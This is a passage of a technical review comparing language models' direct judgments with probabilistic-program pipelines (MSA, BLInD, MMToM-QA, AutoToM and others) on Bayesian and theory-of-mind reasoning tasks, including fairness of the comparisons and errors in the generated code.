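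This is plausible, but the reported measures don't test it. R² and Wasserstein distance compare a system with people on one question at a time, so a system could score well while contradicting itself across questions, or score badly because it reasoned consistently from strange assumptions. To test coherence directly, researchers could check whether a system's predictions for new matches follow from its ratings of the athletes. The overreaction to the canoe loss doesn't settle the matter either, because Llama's mistaken prediction that C would win was consistent with its rating of C as strong.

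Their other explanation is that writing a program makes a language model attend to causal structure. The model has to decide what depends on what, and once the program defines effort as a factor, the calculation has to include it. When the model answers directly, it can overlook effort and treat each win as a sign of strength. This explanation fits the overreaction well, because the program can treat A's loss as an off day only if it keeps effort separate from strength.

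In the MSA, the same Llama writes down the variables, connects them and turns them into code that mostly works, but it doesn't work out the consequences. So neither explanation can be quite as simple as a language model being unable to build a coherent model. Llama's trouble with direct judgment might come from the calculation, or it might handle the structure well only when the prompt takes it through the task in stages.

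The chain-of-thought comparison doesn't separate these possibilities, because Llama's free reasoning doesn't have to include the background description or the list of dependencies that the MSA writes. A more direct test would give Llama its own description and list, or even the finished program, and ask it for the answers, but that test is missing. LIRAS's ablation was similar, and Gemini's poor scores in it suggest that the calculation is the main difficulty, at least for that model and those tasks.

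A follow-up gives evidence about whether a language model needs to run a program. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a language model on the posteriors of probabilistic programs, much as the rational meaning construction paper had suggested in 2023. Before this training, the model spread its probability unevenly, for example by favoring multiples of ten. Afterward, its answers to sports stories like those of the Model Olympics were closer both to the computed posteriors and to people's judgments. The tests included new patterns of results and stories about healthcare. For the healthcare stories, the model's answers were compared with the computed posteriors.

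The trained model answers without writing or running a program, so the faults that Wong and colleagues found in direct judgment aren't inherent to language models. It still learned from answers that programs produced, so its improvement is compatible with the view that people reason much as these programs do. But the improvement weakens the argument that a system must build an explicit model each time it reads a story.

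## Tests that have correct answers

The experiments so far mostly scored systems on how closely their answers matched people's, even where people are wrong. A benchmark with an answer key can, in principle, show that a system reasons better than people. It also makes some failures easier to recognize. On two-option questions, guessing is right about half the time, so a score of 10% means a system keeps making the same mistake.

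The reliability of an answer key depends on where its answers come from. The rules of probability determine the answer when a question states all the probabilities needed. But if a question asks what a woman walking toward a kitchen cabinet is looking for, researchers have to decide which answer is more reasonable, and they may check their decision against people's answers.

### Questions that state the probabilities

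*Reasoning over Uncertain Text by Generative Large Language Models* (Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi, 2024) introduced the Bayesian Linguistic Inference Dataset (BLInD). Each test item describes two to ten events and gives their probabilities. In a shortened version of one example, a green event has a 40% probability of being true. A pink event has a 22% probability of being true if the green event is true, and 87% if it is false. The probability of the pink event is therefore 0.40 × 0.22 + 0.60 × 0.87 = 0.61.

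Each event depends directly on at most one other, and answering each question requires all the events in its description. An existing software library calculates the exact answers. A response counts as correct if it is within 0.01 of the exact answer, and the researchers report that wrong responses were usually far off.

They tested several ways of using GPT-4 on 900 questions, 100 for each number of events. GPT-4 answered directly, used chain of thought, or wrote one of three kinds of code. The first kind was ordinary Python arithmetic, in which GPT-4 works out the formula and the computer does the sums. The second was a Python simulation that draws each event at random, always after the event it depends on, and counts the results. The third was ProbLog, a language that attaches probabilities to logical rules. The example above takes four lines of ProbLog:

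```
0.40::green.
0.22::pink :- green.       % if green is true
0.87::pink :- \+green.     % if green is false
query(pink).
```

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. GPT-4 had three worked examples for every method except the direct answers.

| Method | Two events | Ten events | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 44 | 2 | 14 |
| Chain of thought | 78 | 7 | 29 |
| Python arithmetic | 100 | 7 | 48 |
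| Python simulation | 100 | 88 | 94 |
| ProbLog | 99 | 96 | 98 |

Python arithmetic prevents slips in multiplication, but GPT-4 still has to choose which numbers to multiply and add. With ten events, it did no better using Python arithmetic than using chain of thought. In a simulation or a ProbLog program, GPT-4 only has to describe how the events depend on each other, and an algorithm computes the answer. Both the arithmetic and the simulation ran in Python, so the jump from 7% to 88% shows the benefit of writing a probabilistic model instead of a formula.

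In separate tests, GPT-4 extracted every probability and dependency correctly, even from descriptions of ten events, but it couldn't reliably work out what followed from them. The canoe stories in the previous section left open whether Llama had the same problem. BLInD suggests that it might, although GPT-4 is a different model and the tasks differ.

BLInD's sentences follow fixed templates that correspond almost line by line to ProbLog code, which makes the modeling easy. Nafar and colleagues also tried 100 questions based on more natural stories with at most four variables. GPT-4 got 20% right with direct answers, 65% with chain of thought, 96% with Python arithmetic and 97% with ProbLog. The less rigid wording hardly reduced accuracy, and for such small problems Python arithmetic was nearly as accurate as a probabilistic program.

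A program also has to be valid code. GPT-3.5 reached only 62% with ProbLog, mainly because it struggled to write the language correctly. The GPT-4 results come from a June 2023 version, before models were trained to reason at length, so the 29% for chain of thought doesn't show how well a 2026 model can calculate without a program.

### Questions about someone searching a home

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people want, believe or know. Tests of it rarely state probabilities, so a system that uses Bayes' rule has to get them from somewhere else. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has 600 two-option questions about simulated people looking for everyday objects at home. Half the questions are about goals and half are about beliefs. Each comes with a video clip and a text describing the rooms and the person's actions.

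In one example, Emily walks past a wine glass on a kitchen table and heads for the cabinets. The question is whether she is looking for a wine glass or a cupcake. The video shows that she could have picked up the glass, and the text states that there is a cupcake in the microwave but none in the cabinets. Together, these facts make the cupcake the better answer.

The benchmark's answer key follows the researchers' definitions of seven question types. Neither option in a question is certain, but one should be much more likely. When 180 people answered a sample of 120 questions, the majority chose the researchers' answer on every question. This supports the key, but it also means the benchmark is unlikely to expose an error that most people make. Unlike BLInD scores, its scores depend partly on human judgment.

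Jin and colleagues' own system, BIP-ALM, uses inverse planning. A vision program and GPT-4 turn the video and text into a list of objects, locations and actions. GPT-4 also converts the two options into hypotheses, each with a goal and a belief. A smaller language model, GPT-J or LLaMA 2, then estimates how likely each action is under each hypothesis. NIPE and LaBToM use a planner for this step.

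BIP-ALM multiplies these estimates, so several weak clues can combine into strong evidence. Suppose each of Emily's last five actions is 1.5 times as probable if she wants a cupcake as if she wants a wine glass. Together they favor the cupcake by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1. The language model doesn't write a program for this calculation, because the researchers fixed BIP-ALM's structure in advance.

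The table gives the percentage of correct answers for people, BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2, and direct judgment. The direct judgments come from GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, on the tests with video, and from GPT-4 on the text-only test.

| Information | People | BIP-ALM | GPT-4V or GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video and text | 93.0 | 76.7 | 44.0 |
| Text only | 82.5 | 70.5 | 48.0 |
| Video only | 68.9 | 61.2 | 46.0 |

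GPT-4V's errors followed a pattern, although its overall score of 44% looks like guessing. In 200 questions, someone is about to open a container to get an object they want. The object is inside in 100 of these questions and missing in the other 100. Either way, the better answer is that the person probably thinks it is inside, because otherwise they wouldn't open the container. GPT-4V got 94% right when the object was inside and 13% when it wasn't. A system that assumed people always know where things are would score 100% and 0%. People scored about 96% on both, and BIP-ALM scored 88% and 68%, so it had some of the same trouble.

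In other questions, someone opens a container and closes it without taking anything, which suggests that they want something else. GPT-4V got three of these 75 questions right, while guessing would get about 37. Jin and colleagues suspect that it limited the person's possible goals to the objects in the container.

Adding worked examples or chain of thought didn't consistently help any of the language models. BIP-ALM had learned from 1,000 simulated videos like those in the test, but the researchers report that it beat GPT-4 even without this training. It also worked on 120 extra questions about videos in which real people controlled the character in apartments the model had not seen before.

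### Adding variables when the answer is uncertain

BIP-ALM can handle these questions because its designers already knew that goals, beliefs and the locations of objects would matter. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind the falling-blocks study, built *AutoToM*, which chooses the variables for each question. Like BIP-ALM, it uses a Bayesian network, which specifies which variables directly affect which others and how strongly. The language model GPT-4o supplies both the variables and the probabilities.

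First, GPT-4o lists the situation, actions and speech that the story shows directly. It then proposes the smallest set of hidden variables that could be enough to answer the question, suggests a few possible values for each, and estimates the probabilities that connect them. For example, it might estimate how likely a person is to open a fridge if they want wine and think the wine is inside. AutoToM discards unlikely values and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each answer.

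It then decides whether this set of variables is good enough, using a score that Zhang and colleagues call the model's utility:

```
utility = −(uncertainty of the answer)
          − 0.02 × (number of hidden variables)
```

AutoToM measures uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 when one answer is certain and 0.693 when two answers are equally likely. If the utility is at least −0.693, AutoToM answers. Otherwise, it tries adding another hidden variable, such as the person's goal, their belief, what they saw, or what they think another person believes. It keeps the addition that raises the utility most. If no addition helps enough, it adds an earlier moment of the story and repeats these steps.

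One example is about Kavya, a florist who sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey then nibbles the petals without her knowing, and she starts arranging the roses into a bouquet. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh or damaged.

| Hidden variables | Probability that she believes they are fresh | Uncertainty | Cost of variables | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What she saw, what she believes | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.04 | −0.733 |
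| The same, plus her goal | 0.97 | 0.135 | 0.06 | −0.195 |

The first model leaves out Kavya's action and doesn't favor either answer. The second includes her goal of making a beautiful bouquet, so her use of the roses becomes evidence that she thinks they are fresh. Most readers wouldn't need this inference, because "unbeknownst to her" already gives the answer. The example shows how the revision works, but also that the first model left out an obvious clue.

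AutoToM's stopping rule is lenient. With two possible answers and two hidden variables, it accepts an answer once that answer's probability reaches about 0.64. The rule also measures confidence rather than correctness, so if a bad assumption makes the wrong answer look certain, the rule won't prompt AutoToM to revise its model.

Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM on five benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for AutoToM, for a version with variables that people specified, and for GPT-4o alone.

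| Benchmark | Questions about | AutoToM | With specified variables | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | Where people think objects are | 88.3 | 88.8 | 77.0 |
| BigToM | One person's beliefs or actions | 86.9 | 86.8 | 82.4 |
| MMToM-QA | Someone searching a home | 75.5 | 79.8 | 44.0 |
| MuMA-ToM | Several people's goals and beliefs | 81.4 | 84.0 | 63.6 |
| Hi-ToM | Beliefs about other people's beliefs | 72.5 | 74.0 | 50.0 |
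| Average | | 80.9 | 82.7 | 63.4 |

AutoToM did better than GPT-4o on every benchmark, but it made about 30 calls to a language model per question. The gain ranged from 4.5 percentage points on BigToM to 31.5 on MMToM-QA, and the MMToM-QA gain accounts for more than a third of the average difference. AutoToM was still well below the 93% that people scored on MMToM-QA. Choosing its own variables lowered its average score by less than two points.

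Adding variables raised AutoToM's average score from 76.9% to 80.9%. It helped most on BigToM, but scores on MMToM-QA were slightly better without it. The right variables for MMToM-QA are almost always the same, so there is little to discover. A version that always used the same variables (what one person sees, believes and wants) scored 79.8% on MMToM-QA but only 50.8% on MuMA-ToM, where people also think about each other. Changing the model therefore helps mainly when the questions vary.

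AutoToM also chooses from a much narrower range of models than the MSA does. It can add a variable for a goal or a belief, but not for something like a pulled muscle. For each moment of the story, it chooses from a set of 30 combinations of variables based on existing theories of how people make decisions.

The first version of the study, from February 2025, included no models trained to reason at length. In the abstract of the later conference version, Zhang and colleagues claim that AutoToM outperforms "even large reasoning models". An online summary of *AutoToM* lists its average as 82.4%, compared with 73.9% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. By these figures, o3-mini, which uses no explicit Bayesian model, closed more than half of the gap between GPT-4o and AutoToM.

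### Bayesian reasoning in words

AutoToM combines a language model's guesses with an exact calculation, but a system can also follow the structure of Bayesian reasoning more loosely. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) introduced thought-tracing, a method that works entirely with hypotheses in ordinary language. It borrows from sequential Monte Carlo, an algorithm that tracks several hypotheses and changes their weights as evidence arrives.

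Suppose the hypotheses are "Mark wants the wine" and "Mark wants the salmon", with equal weights at first. Mark opens a cabinet that contains wine and closes it again. If, for illustration, this action has a probability of 0.1 under the first hypothesis and 0.6 under the second, the weights become 0.14 and 0.86. His next action changes them again. The language model judges how well each hypothesis explains what Mark did, without a world model written in code.

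Thought-tracing improved language models' performance on four theory-of-mind benchmarks and outperformed o3-mini and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Keeping track of competing explanations and testing them against each action can therefore help even without a program. But the paper also reports that the method makes errors when generating hypotheses about goals, and that it is less reliable than explicit Bayesian models in closed settings, where the possibilities are known in advance.

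Zhang and colleagues also tested SimToM, a simpler method that asks a language model to take a character's perspective before answering, with no weights or Bayesian calculation. With GPT-4o, it scored 71.0% on Hi-ToM, a test of nested beliefs, and finished only three questions out of 200 behind AutoToM. Most of AutoToM's advantage over GPT-4o on these questions may therefore come from working out who knows what. The same prompt barely helped GPT-4o on MMToM-QA, where it scored 51.0%, and lowered its score on MuMA-ToM.

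### Where the theory-of-mind benchmarks stand now

MMToM-QA was difficult for GPT-4V, but it may no longer be difficult for the best systems. On its *theory of mind reasoning* page, the leaderboard site Wizwand lists a system called UserHarness at 98.5% on MMToM-QA and 95.9% on MuMA-ToM. People scored 93.0% on MMToM-QA and, according to Wizwand's *Theory of Mind Question Answering on MuMa-ToM*, 93.5% on MuMA-ToM. As of April 2026, the MuMA-ToM page also listed two systems that use GPT-4o, PDDL-MIND at 88.8% and AutoToM at 81.4%.

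The leaderboard doesn't explain how UserHarness works, so that system's scores aren't evidence for or against explicit models. Entries for the same benchmark may also use different questions. The site lists GPT-4 at 95.5% on BigToM, while GPT-4o scored 82.4% in the AutoToM study. Zhang and colleagues note that some earlier studies left out the questions that require inferring a belief from an action, on which GPT-4o scored only about 63%.

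Language models have also improved on a stricter kind of test. *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a measure that gives credit for a scenario only if a model answers every version of the question correctly. A model that is right about a belief when asked one way and wrong when asked another gets no credit, even if it answers four of the scenario's five questions correctly.

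GPT-4 had the best score on this measure in 2023, at 12.3. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60, compared with 87.5 for people. Direct judgment still lacks the built-in consistency of answers from a single program, but it now scores far higher than it did in 2023.

### When the language model has to guess the probabilities

ProbLog gave GPT-4 its large gain on BLInD because every number in the program was correct. In most everyday stories, the language model has to supply the numbers, and an exact calculation carries any errors in them into the answer. Suppose a language model guessed that the probability of the pink event when the green event is false is 0.70 instead of 0.87. The same formula would then give 0.51 instead of 0.61, even though the program's logic was correct.

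Errors in estimated probabilities matter less when a system only has to choose between two answers. Suppose a man opens a fridge, and AutoToM estimates the probability of this action at 0.6 if he thinks there is wine inside and 0.1 if he doesn't. With equal priors, the probability that he expects wine is 0.86. If the estimates were 0.9 and 0.3, it would be 0.75. AutoToM picks the same answer either way and gets the same score. Its multiple-choice scores are therefore weak evidence that its probabilities are accurate. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4o's estimates can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar.

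The natural remedy is to ask the language model for judgments it makes more reliably than numerical ones. *BIRD* (2024) has a language model suggest what might explain an outcome and make coarse classifications, then fits a Bayesian network to these judgments. The paper reports that the resulting probabilities outperformed the model's direct estimates by 30%, and that the method did better than chain of thought on decision-making tasks. Explicit structure can therefore help even when nobody supplies the numbers, perhaps because several rough judgments contain more information than a single overall guess. *Let's Think Var-by-Var* (2024) also gets the probabilities for reasoning about a particular question from a language model.

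The gains in these studies are on different scales, so they don't show exactly how much of the benefit disappears when a model has to guess the probabilities. On BLInD, switching from chain of thought to ProbLog raised GPT-4's accuracy from 29% to 98%. AutoToM's average gain over GPT-4o was 17.5 points, on questions where guessing is often right. A direct test would use the same stories with and without stated probabilities and compare the program's advantage over direct judgment in each case.

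Running more programs wouldn't necessarily correct a bad guess. In *Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (Garg, Israel and colleagues, 2026), the random choices are parts of the code itself. If a language model writes `0 + 2` when asked to add the smallest positive even number to the smallest prime, the method can replace the 0 with other digits, according to the probabilities the model gave them. This produces many more candidate programs with little extra computation, and it improved accuracy by up to 7% on tests of mathematics and coding. The method helps when the model gave the right digit a reasonable chance and a checker can recognize the right program. There is no such checker for a story about a pulled muscle, and the model's uncertainty about which digit to write is different from an athlete's chance of getting hurt.

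## Whether the comparisons treated the language models fairly

When a pipeline matches people better than direct judgment does, the program is only one possible reason. Researchers also gave each pipeline help that the language model did not get when it answered on its own. The table lists this help for the five main studies that used people's judgments as the standard.

| Pipeline | Worked examples in the prompt | Parts the researchers wrote | Checks and repetition | What direct judgment received |
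|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling blocks | Ten translations | World model, link to a physics engine | 40 ratings, each from ten simulated scenes | Participants' instructions; in one version, ten descriptions with human answers |
| NIPE | Two or three stories with code | Planner, map generator, most rules | Translations that failed a check were thrown out | Participants' instructions, no examples |
| LaBToM | 36 translations | Planner, belief model, thresholds | A grammar that blocks invalid formulas | At most, images, a written account of the moves and four human ratings |
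| LIRAS | A tutorial and a toy problem | Inference engine | New code until the pipeline ran | The same task instructions, with chain of thought |
| MSA | Complete models of the other two sports and of one or two other subjects | Functions for the order of events | Eight drafts of the background, a check that the program runs, 500 or 1,000 samples | Participants' instructions and the story |

The models that answered directly also had some advantages. In the NIPE study, the pipeline used GPT-3.5 for translation, while the stronger GPT-4 answered directly. LIRAS, which uses a small Gemini model, was compared with o3.

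Whether a planner or a physics engine is an unfair advantage depends on the claim. Researchers who claim only that their whole system predicts people better than a language model does can include any component. But if they claim that the program is the reason for the better predictions, a hand-written planner is a confound, a second difference between the two conditions that could produce the same result. The MSA is the most useful case to examine because it has no planner or physics engine, so most of its extra help is in the prompt.

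### Worked examples for one side only

For a canoe story, the MSA's prompt includes worked examples of a tug-of-war and a biathlon. Each example shows the story, its translation, the background knowledge, the list of dependencies and the finished program. Wong and colleagues also added an example about synchronized diving and, in the first two experiments, one about students taking an exam. The Llama that answered directly received the story and the participants' instructions, with the demonstration videos described in words.

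Besides showing how to write WebPPL, the examples show how a lasting trait and a changing one can combine to decide a result, and what sort of numbers to use. Wong and colleagues report that the generated models were often "overly influenced" by the examples. In Experiment 2, the stories include little about how the variables combine, and the examples could supply that information only to the pipeline. Experiment 1 is a partial control, because its stories explained the variables and their relationships to people and models alike, and the MSA still often matched people better.

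The prompts were most unequal in Experiment 3, where the MSA had its largest lead. For that experiment, the researchers wrote extended examples for the MSA that showed how to build a new detail from an added comment into the model of a story. The Llama model that answered directly received no such examples. This difference is another reason to doubt that novelty alone explains the larger lead.

The design amounts to two cells of a table with four:

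| | Llama answers directly | Llama writes a program, which then runs |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and story only | Tested | Not tested |
| Worked examples as well | Not tested | Tested |

Filling the lower left cell would do most to separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the program. Llama would see the same example stories, background descriptions and lists of dependencies, followed by the example programs' answers instead of their code. It would then write a description and a list for the new story and answer the questions. For each simulated participant, the MSA generates a translation, eight drafts and a program, while the chain-of-thought version writes one response, so Llama should also write eight drafts and keep the best. If the MSA still did better, its advantage would have to come from writing and running the program.

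The upper right cell is harder to test, because Llama may not write valid WebPPL without examples. Researchers could keep only the exam example, which shows the syntax without describing a sport. If the MSA's fit then dropped sharply, much of the sports knowledge that seemed to be Llama's would have come from the researchers.

Two earlier experiments give some evidence of what matched prompts would show. In the blocks study, giving Codex ten descriptions with human answers didn't improve its R² overall, though the examples didn't explain how people had reached those answers. On BLInD, GPT-4 had three worked examples each for chain of thought and for code, and it still did far better with ProbLog, so unequal examples can't explain that gap. But BLInD problems include every probability and the sports stories don't, so the gap may not carry over.

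Checking that each program runs gives the pipeline a smaller advantage. The check doesn't use the human answers, so it can't select the programs that agree with people. But the pipeline gets another try when the code is too garbled to run, whereas a garbled chain of thought still ends in a number, which goes into the average.

### Five answers or a thousand samples

In the MSA study, each program produced 1,000 samples per question (500 in Experiment 3), while Llama gave five numbers per question. Each method had ten simulated participants, so the programs produced 10,000 samples per question in total (5,000 in Experiment 3) and Llama gave 50 numbers.

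A difference in sample size alone can change the Wasserstein distance. Suppose two systems both match people's beliefs exactly, with answers spread evenly over the ten buckets of the scale, but one is represented by 50 independent draws and the other by 10,000. Compared with 100 human answers, which are also noisy, the first system would be about 5.2 points away on average and the second about 3.0, on a scale of 100. These figures only indicate the rough size of the effect, because the real answers aren't independent. All the samples from one program share its assumptions, and each of Llama's numbers depends on the ones before it. Wong and colleagues note that Llama's sharply peaked answers could be an artifact of collecting five at a time. Drawing five samples from each program would remove the imbalance without new human data.

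Having too few answers affects correlations much less, and can't account for a large gap in R². Suppose that Llama's answers to a single question have a standard deviation of 20 points, and that its true average answers have the same standard deviation across questions. With 50 independent answers per question, noise in the averages would lower R² by about 2%. Even if the five numbers in each run were identical, leaving only ten independent answers, R² would fall by about 9%, for example from 0.80 to 0.73.

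Temperature controls how random a language model's output is. The model gives each possible next piece of text a score, and the software divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. If "70" and "50" are the only options and "70" scores two points higher, the model picks "70" 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, 98% at 0.5 and 73% at 2. Wong and colleagues used 1.0 for direct answers, and between 0.2 and 0.5 for the pipeline's translations, descriptions and programs.

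They chose 1.0 because at lower temperatures the direct answers varied too little to match the spread of people's answers. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports the effect of tuning Llama-3-8B's temperature on a different task, the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU. Tuning lowered a measure that penalizes confident wrong answers from 1.69 to 1.01, the same value that training on probabilistic programs achieved without tuning. Adjusting one number may therefore correct a good deal of overconfidence, and LaBToM, on the pipeline side, had several numbers fitted to people's ratings.

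Researchers can also avoid sampling altogether. The study that trained Llama-3-8B on program answers used the probability the model gave to each whole number from 0 to 100 to calculate a mean answer, which was more accurate than the model's single most likely answer. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison of language models with people, found that a model's repeated answers to the same question hardly varied, so the researchers asked each model to write out a distribution over the possible responses. The same system could look much less like people under one of these methods than under another.

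Human fit measures how well a system predicts people's judgments, but the MSA study gave the language models the participants' task of judging the athletes. Asking for a prediction doesn't necessarily help. In an experiment from the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Alice leaves her violin in a blue container, and her sister moves it to a red one while Alice is out. GPT-5 had to predict the probability that people would give to the blue container. It predicted 80–85%, while people gave 59–71%. About half of its written reasoning mentioned research findings, such as studies in which 80–90% of people choose the original container. GPT-5 seems to have relied on studies it remembered, which were a poor guide to this version of the task.

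### Reasoning models and larger models

Most of the direct judgments in these comparisons came from Codex, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B, which all predate the practice of training models to reason at length. In 2022, also before that practice, Katherine Collins and colleagues found that language models differed more from people as scenarios became more novel, a result that Wong and colleagues see as parallel to their own.

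Wong and colleagues call for tests against reasoning models. They expect such models to answer the sports questions better, but also to write better probabilistic programs inside an MSA, so the gap between the MSA and direct judgment could widen or narrow. On the existing stories, it would probably narrow, because the MSA's fit was already generally within the range of agreement between two halves of the participants. Better programs could therefore hardly improve its score, while direct judgment could still improve. The one reasoning model in the main studies, o3, came close to LIRAS on most of the maze tasks.

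*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence from a game in which one of four buttons is biased. The biased button shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red half the time. A player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. Each red result multiplies the weight on that button, relative to the others, by 1.8 (0.9/0.5), and each green result multiplies it by 0.2 (0.1/0.5). After two reds on button A, the probability that A is biased rises from 0.25 to 0.52. One green on A then lowers it to 0.18.

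The game tests two skills separately, choosing which buttons to press and drawing the right conclusion from the results. The researchers compared each player with an ideal one, who wins 67.8% of games. People won about 61%, and so did the best language model, GPT-5 mini. In eight models tested with both low and high reasoning effort, more reasoning reduced the loss from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points and the loss from poor button choices by only 3.0. Several models drew conclusions as well as people or better, but every model chose buttons worse than people did.

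The sports stories, mazes and block descriptions require only the second skill, because participants and models receive all the evidence at once. That is a good reason to expect reasoning models to do better on them than Llama did, but it doesn't prove that they would. The button game states all its probabilities and has a correct answer, whereas readers of a story about a tired canoeist must estimate the probabilities themselves.

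The results in *CogGym* are less favorable to direct judgment. Wu and colleagues ran 50 language models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, on 258 experiments from 100 papers about everyday reasoning. On experiments presented in text, the best model reached an average R² of 0.59, compared with 0.93 for agreement among people. The researchers estimated the human figure for full groups rather than halves, which makes it a stricter standard than the noise ceilings in earlier studies. Among models with published weights, larger ones matched people better. Once the researchers accounted for size, however, newer models did not match people's average answers on text significantly better than older ones.

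In the 11 experiments with published accuracy figures, Wu and colleagues found little evidence that the models differ from people because they reason better. People averaged 0.79 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.73, a difference that could be due to chance, and Gemini matched people's answers most closely where its accuracy was highest relative to theirs. But 11 experiments are few, and the researchers had deliberately sought out tasks that people do well. Noisy data is a less likely explanation for the differences. When 521 new participants repeated 15 of the experiments, their answers matched the original ones with an average R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini's.

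Gemini could name the source paper for 29 of 175 experiments from their materials alone. How closely its guesses matched the real titles was not significantly related to how well its judgments matched people's. This weakens the suspicion that Llama did better at tug-of-war than at canoe racing because it had read about tug-of-war. It doesn't rule that out, because a model can benefit from text it has read without being able to name the paper.

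*CogGym* includes a version of Gerstenberg and Goodman's ping-pong experiment, so newer models have been tested on at least one precursor of the sports stories. But its averages cover only language models, so they don't show whether a pipeline would have done better on the same experiments. An R² of 0.59 across hundreds of experiments also isn't comparable with the MSA's scores on a few sports.

In the study that trained Llama-3-8B on program answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro also answered stories much like those of the Model Olympics. Its average error was larger than that of the much smaller Llama, even when the researchers averaged 100 of Gemini's answers. They call this surprising, but they measured error against the posterior probabilities from a generated program, not against people's judgments. A story rarely determines those probabilities, and some of the program answers look doubtful. In one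 story, a pickleball pair loses narrowly after a long day, in a howling wind. The program put the pair's chance of comfortably winning a rematch in calm weather the next morning at 0, so a reader who said 20% would be scored as 20 points wrong.

None of this replaces the test that Wong and colleagues asked for, in which one current reasoning model answers questions about the everyday stories directly and also writes the programs, and both sets of answers are compared with people's judgments.

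### Training a language model instead of running a program

The comparisons so far mostly use language models as their developers released them. Probabilistic programs could also be compared with a language model trained for the task, either on people's answers or on the answers of a Bayesian calculation.

Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, takes the first route. They trained Llama 3.1 70B, a model of the same family and size as the MSA's, on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly all of the experiments, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing cognitive models did. Wong and colleagues say that the MSA still needs to be compared with Centaur.

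Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the task instructions from several experiments and found that Centaur often still predicted people's choices well. A participant who had never seen the instructions could not have done the task, so Centaur may rely on patterns in the sequence of choices. Guiomar and colleagues argue more broadly that similar behavior isn't enough to show that a language model uses the same computations as people. This criticism matters more to someone developing a theory of the mind than to someone who only wants predictions. It also applies to the MSA, whose good fit doesn't show that people write anything like a program in their heads.

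Linlu Qiu and colleagues took the second route with Bayesian teaching. They trained language models to imitate a hand-coded Bayesian assistant that recommends flights. In each round, the models learned from the assistant's single recommendation. The skill carried over to similar recommendation tasks.

Training on probabilistic programs, the approach of the Llama-3-8B study, uses the whole posterior. The researchers had language models write nearly 15,000 stories about sports, healthcare and other subjects, with a program for each. They then trained Llama to give each number from 0 to 100 the probability that the program gave it, by minimizing

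```
loss = − Σ p(k) × log q(k)
```

where p(k) is the program's probability for the number k and q(k) is the language model's. The loss is smallest when the two distributions are identical. If a program puts half its probability on 20 and half on 80, the trained model should do the same. A version that trained only on the mean would learn to answer 50, and this version did worse on nearly every outside test.

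Training raised the R² between Llama-3-8B's average answers to the sports questions and people's from 0.509 to 0.775, compared with 0.769 for the MSA's programs. The trained model therefore doesn't need a program when it answers to match people's average judgments on these stories about as well as the MSA does. It is also far smaller than the model that wrote the MSA's programs.

It still needed thousands of programs for training, and it learned from stories built on the same kinds of tournament, although the researchers held out some patterns of results for testing. Its skill transferred less well to other problems. On Qiu and colleagues' flight recommendations, its accuracy rose only from 37.8% to 39.3%, compared with 33% for guessing among the three flights.

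Training also doesn't guarantee that a model's answers are consistent with each other. The researchers edited one story in eight steps so that a player, Jamal, looked stronger each time. The trained model's estimate of his strength generally rose with each step, while the untrained model's estimate rose but leveled off toward the end. This tests the answers to one question across versions of a story. It doesn't test whether the model's answers to different questions about a single version agree with each other, as a program's must.

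## Errors found by reading the programs

A pipeline produces code that researchers can inspect when it gets something wrong, whereas a language model trained to answer without a program does not. Reading the code can reveal differences that a score doesn't show, since two pipelines can match people equally well even if one has sound programs and the other has errors that happen to cancel out.

### Where a program can go wrong

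| Stage | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a sentence | The code means something different from the English | In the falling-blocks study, "several" became "more than one" |
| Choosing variables | The program has no way to represent a relevant fact | A newcomer's lack of skill becomes low strength and low effort |
| Coding the description | The code departs from the system's own description | An energy drink helps an athlete in every match |
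| Running the program | The code is invalid or never returns an answer | GPT-3.5 often failed to write valid ProbLog |

Code that won't run is the easiest error to catch, because the pipeline can reject it automatically. In NIPE, the system for the gameshow stories, GPT-3.5 wrote translations at a temperature of 1.2, and Ying and colleagues threw out any that failed tests of syntax and meaning, but they don't report how many. NIPE's close fit to people's answers therefore shows how well it performs once it has a usable translation, not how often GPT-3.5 produces one. The best translation accuracy reported for LaBToM was 91%.

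The newcomer and the energy drink come from programs that ran. Both are in the MSA study. In one story, a participant's comment described Quinn as a newcomer with far fewer hours on the water than the other canoeists. Llama's background description stated that an inexperienced racer puts in less effort and is "probably less strong". In simplified notation, its program has this definition:

```
inexperienced(person) = effort(person) < effort threshold
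                        and strength(person) < strength threshold
```

Given that Quinn is inexperienced, the program treats it as certain that he is weak and makes little effort, although the description only made weakness probable. The program can't represent the possibility that Quinn is strong and tries hard but rows slowly because his technique is poor. A separate variable for skill, with low skill reducing rowing speed, would have fixed the problem.

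In the other story, Ness has an energy drink that has just taken effect. In Llama's description, the drink affects the match in which the athlete took it. But the published line of code multiplies the pull by 1.3 for any athlete who took a drink and doesn't refer to a match. Unless another part of the program limits the effect, Ness gets the boost in every match, including earlier ones. The program would then attribute Ness's earlier wins partly to the drink and underestimate Ness's strength.

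### Patterns in the MSA's programs

Wong and colleagues inspected the MSA's code by hand and describe several recurring problems, but they don't count how often each one occurs.

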